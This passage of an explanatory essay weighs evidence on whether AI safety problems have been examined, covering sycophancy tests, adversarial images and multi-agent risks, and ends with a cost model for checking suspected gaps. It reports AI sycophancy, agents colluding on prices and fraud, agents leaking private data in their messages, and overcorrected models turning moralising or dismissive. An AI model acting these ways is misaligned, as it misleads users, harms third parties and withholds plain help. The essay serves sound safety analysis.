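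The weakest part of this calculation is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because a flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. In the paper's own best example, an earlier American collider ran for five years on a safety case that relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived cosmic rays. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than an earlier published estimate. Similarly, METR found Anthropic's evidence for a very low risk inadequate but agreed with the conclusion.

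The formula therefore can't establish that something is dangerous, but it does limit how much reassurance one argument can provide. Anyone who wants more needs a second argument that could hold even if the first failed. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. By contrast, physicists could describe how the collider might cause a disaster.

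### Three AI problems

The seven signs give different results for sycophancy, altered images that fool classifiers, and harm from many AI agents interacting.

| Sign | Sycophancy | Altered images | Interacting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise statement | Several competing ones | Yes, for small changes | For some kinds of harm |
| Named owner | Each developer, for its own models | No single owner | Usually nobody for the whole system |
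| Published tests, including failures | Yes | Yes, for over a decade | Yes, mostly in simulations |
| Independent attempts to defeat fixes | Some | Many, mostly successful | Few established fixes to attack |
| Measured residual risk | Varies with the test | About one error in four on a standard test | Not for live systems |
| Visible failures | Often pleasant for the user | Hidden by design | Sometimes |
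| Tests repeated after changes | On many new models | With each new kind of attack | Little evidence from live systems |
| Status | Examined but open | Examined but open | Partly unexamined |

Researchers have measured sycophancy for years, but they measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separately measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it repeats the user's opinion, and how often it flatters the user's self-image. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test of how quickly a model gives way under repeated pressure. A developer could greatly improve its model's results on one of these tests and barely change them on the others.

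Even a single test may not measure what it appears to. In the SycEval test, models gave way more often when the user objected before they answered than when the user objected afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that in the mildest versions of the test, the early objection named a particular wrong answer and the later one didn't. When they made both objections name an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. They used only three fairly small models, so the size of the effect may differ in the best ones. But the flaw was in the test's wording, which was the same for every model.

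*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) describes a way sycophancy could look cured when it isn't. Parikh asked 106 models to approve one of two reasonable choices, such as a name for a cat. In the neutral version, the user asks, "Is Luna the better choice?" In another, the user says Luna is the better choice and adds "right?" Older models tended to agree more often with the "right?" version than with the neutral one, while many newer models agreed less often. A tester who used only the "right?" version might conclude that the newer models were no longer sycophantic.

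But when the user said they had settled on the name Luna and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 percentage points across all models. One model, GPT-5.6-Luna, was 28 points less likely to agree when the user added "right?" and 48 points more likely when the user said they had already decided. Agreeing about a cat's name does no harm, and Parikh couldn't tell a "no" from a refusal to choose. Still, the result is good evidence that a model can resist one phrasing without resisting the user's wishes in general.

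Correcting sycophancy can also create the opposite fault. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than the previous version, but was discouraging, dismissive or moralising slightly more often. Developers who measured only sycophancy would have missed this.

**Altered images.** Of the three problems, this one is the most clearly stated. In the usual test, an attacker can change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the score is how many images the classifier still labels correctly. Independent researchers have defeated most of the proposed defences, and their results are public. An outsider can therefore be confident that many capable people have worked on the problem and that it is still unsolved.

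A good score on the standard test still doesn't show that a driverless car would read a road sign correctly, because someone who puts a sticker on the sign can change part of the image as much as they like. The 3/n rule doesn't help either, since an attacker doesn't pick photographs at random. Even if a classifier labels a million ordinary photographs correctly, the attacker will look for the rare changes that make it fail.

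**Interacting agents.** People increasingly give AI agents tasks that involve dealing with other agents, such as trading or negotiating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways this can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two delivery robots each wait for the other to go through a door. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high.

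Hammond and colleagues complained that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. A test of one agent can miss the danger even if it measures that agent's error rate perfectly. Suppose 100 agents each make a serious mistake 1 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, on average one agent is wrong at any moment and the others can carry on. If all 100 run on the same model and react in the same way, they all fail together 1 percent of the time.

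Simulated markets provide some evidence that a market can become riskier as each trader improves. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced ordinary trading programs with agents based on language models. When the agents relied on the same misleading information, the market could become less stable than one where uninformed traders acted more or less at random. More capable models behaved more alike, which could increase this risk.

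*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven leading models in simulated bank runs, in which depositors cause a collapse by withdrawing their money because they fear that others will. Nobody had told any agent to cause trouble, but 77 percent of the basic simulations ended in failure. The failure rate was 83 percent in a similar simulation of lenders deciding whether to renew a loan. These simulations show that sensible agents can produce a bad result together, but not that AI agents are worse than people, since human depositors also start runs. How often such failures happen in a real bank would depend on rules that the simulation may not include.

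Researchers have quickly begun to test for such problems. By May 2026, Li and colleagues had found 40 safety tests for agents. Nine of them were mainly about harm from interaction, more than for any of the other nine kinds of risk they considered. In one of the nine, allowing agents to collude roughly doubled their success at financial fraud. Another tested for leaks of private information in groups of agents. Checking only the group's final output missed about 42 percent of them, because the agents also leaked information in their messages to one another.

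All nine tests gave agents a limited set of tools and ran in sandboxes, closed environments where agents can do no real damage. Li and colleagues found no test of how one agent's error spreads through a system in real use, or of how large groups behave over long periods. The count of nine therefore makes the subject look better covered than it is. On this evidence, chains of failures among agents from different companies were still largely unexamined, although collusion in a small simulated market has now been examined.

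Problems also differ in whether familiar engineering methods can fix them. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that engineers can reduce miscoordination with shared standards and better error handling, as they have for other networks. Conflict and collusion are harder to remove because the agents may be doing what serves their goals. For example, two pricing agents that keep prices high are working properly from their owners' point of view.

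The other weak point is unclear responsibility. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. For most, the experts gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and thought users and the public were most exposed. That answer is reasonable for a fault in one model, but if agents from three companies together crash a market, each developer could show that its own agent had passed its tests.

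Some failures of this kind are already visible, including the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. This would help researchers state the problem behind an alarming story precisely and devise a test for it.

### What to do about a suspected gap

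Someone who suspects that experts have overlooked a danger should start by searching for it under other names. A search for only "multi-agent AI safety" would miss much of the relevant work. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats many agents that share one model as a case of systemic risk, the term economists use for failures that spread through a whole financial system. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents inside companies, notes that organisation theorists anticipated several of the same problems. They wrote about groupthink and about "normal accidents", which arise from how the parts of a complicated system interact. Security engineers have long studied the "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

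An AI chatbot can suggest other names to search for. Given Parikh's results, asking "What do other fields call this?" is better than saying that nobody has studied the problem and asking the chatbot to agree. The person should then check that the works it mentions exist. Finding an old literature doesn't show that the safety problem has been solved. For example, economists may understand bank runs very well without ever having tested AI agents in one.

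The next step is to ask a specialist what test would reveal the problem and whether anyone has run it. This is more useful than asking whether the problem is serious, which invites her to report her general confidence. The bridge engineer might answer that an ultrasonic scan would show the crack and that the last one was in March, or that a scan would show it but nobody has done one. In the second case, the driver has found a real gap in the inspections. The engineer might instead explain why the worry is mistaken, which saves everyone time.

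If the gap still looks real, the person should report it to whoever owns the problem and describe the test and what she has already ruled out. If an attacker could use the flaw, she should report it privately to the developer before anyone publishes it. If the problem has no owner, a regulator or an independent evaluator may be able to act. California's law on frontier developers also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public about critical safety incidents.

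Checking is worthwhile when

cost of checking < P(the problem is open) × P(checking leads to a fix) × loss avoided

The loss avoided is an average, so a flaw with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 million in damage has an expected loss of $100,000.

Most alarms raised by outsiders are mistaken, or experts have already answered them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said in July 2025 that only about 5 percent of the security reports the project had received that year described real vulnerabilities. Suppose the same share holds more generally, so that of 100 people with a worry, five have found a real, open problem, and suppose that 15 of the others have noticed something experts have already dealt with and 80 are mistaken.

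Each of the 100 people spends an evening searching, which costs $200 of their time. Half of the mistaken people then stop, as do 12 of the 15 whose worry experts had already answered. The other 48 each ask a specialist, at a cost of $300 for both people's time. The specialists dismiss all but four of the remaining false alarms, but also dismiss one of the five real problems. The remaining eight people each send a report, which costs its recipient $2,000 to investigate.

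| Stage | People | Real problems among them | Cost per person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 100 | 5 | $200 | $20,000 |
| Ask a specialist | 48 | 5 | $300 | $14,400 |
| Report | 8 | 4 | $2,000 | $16,000 |

The whole process costs $50,400, or $504 for each person who started. If one in four reports of a real problem leads to a fix that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the process produces one such fix. In the rule's terms, the chance that the problem is open is 5 percent, and the chance that checking leads to a fix is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent. For a flaw with an expected loss of $100,000, checking is worth 0.05 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $1,000 on average, about twice its $504 cost. Checking breaks even when the expected loss from the flaw is $50,400.

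These figures are invented, except for the 5 percent, which comes from a single software project. If only one worry in 100 were real, checking would break even at an expected loss of about $220,000. That is still small compared with the harm a serious fault in a widely used AI model could do, so spending an evening searching can be worthwhile even if nearly every worry turns out to be unfounded.

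Reporting a worry without doing the earlier steps is much less efficient. If all 100 people did this, recipients would spend $200,000 to learn of five real problems. Even if they still fixed one in four of those problems, each fix would cost $160,000 instead of about $50,000. They would probably fix fewer, because people tire of false alarms.

Anyone can use the rule to justify checking by imagining a large enough loss, which was Pinker's complaint about the killer gerbils. Asking for a test protects well against this. If neither the worried person nor a specialist can think of an observation or experiment that would provide evidence about the danger, checking has almost no chance of leading to a fix, and there is little reason to continue until somebody thinks of one.
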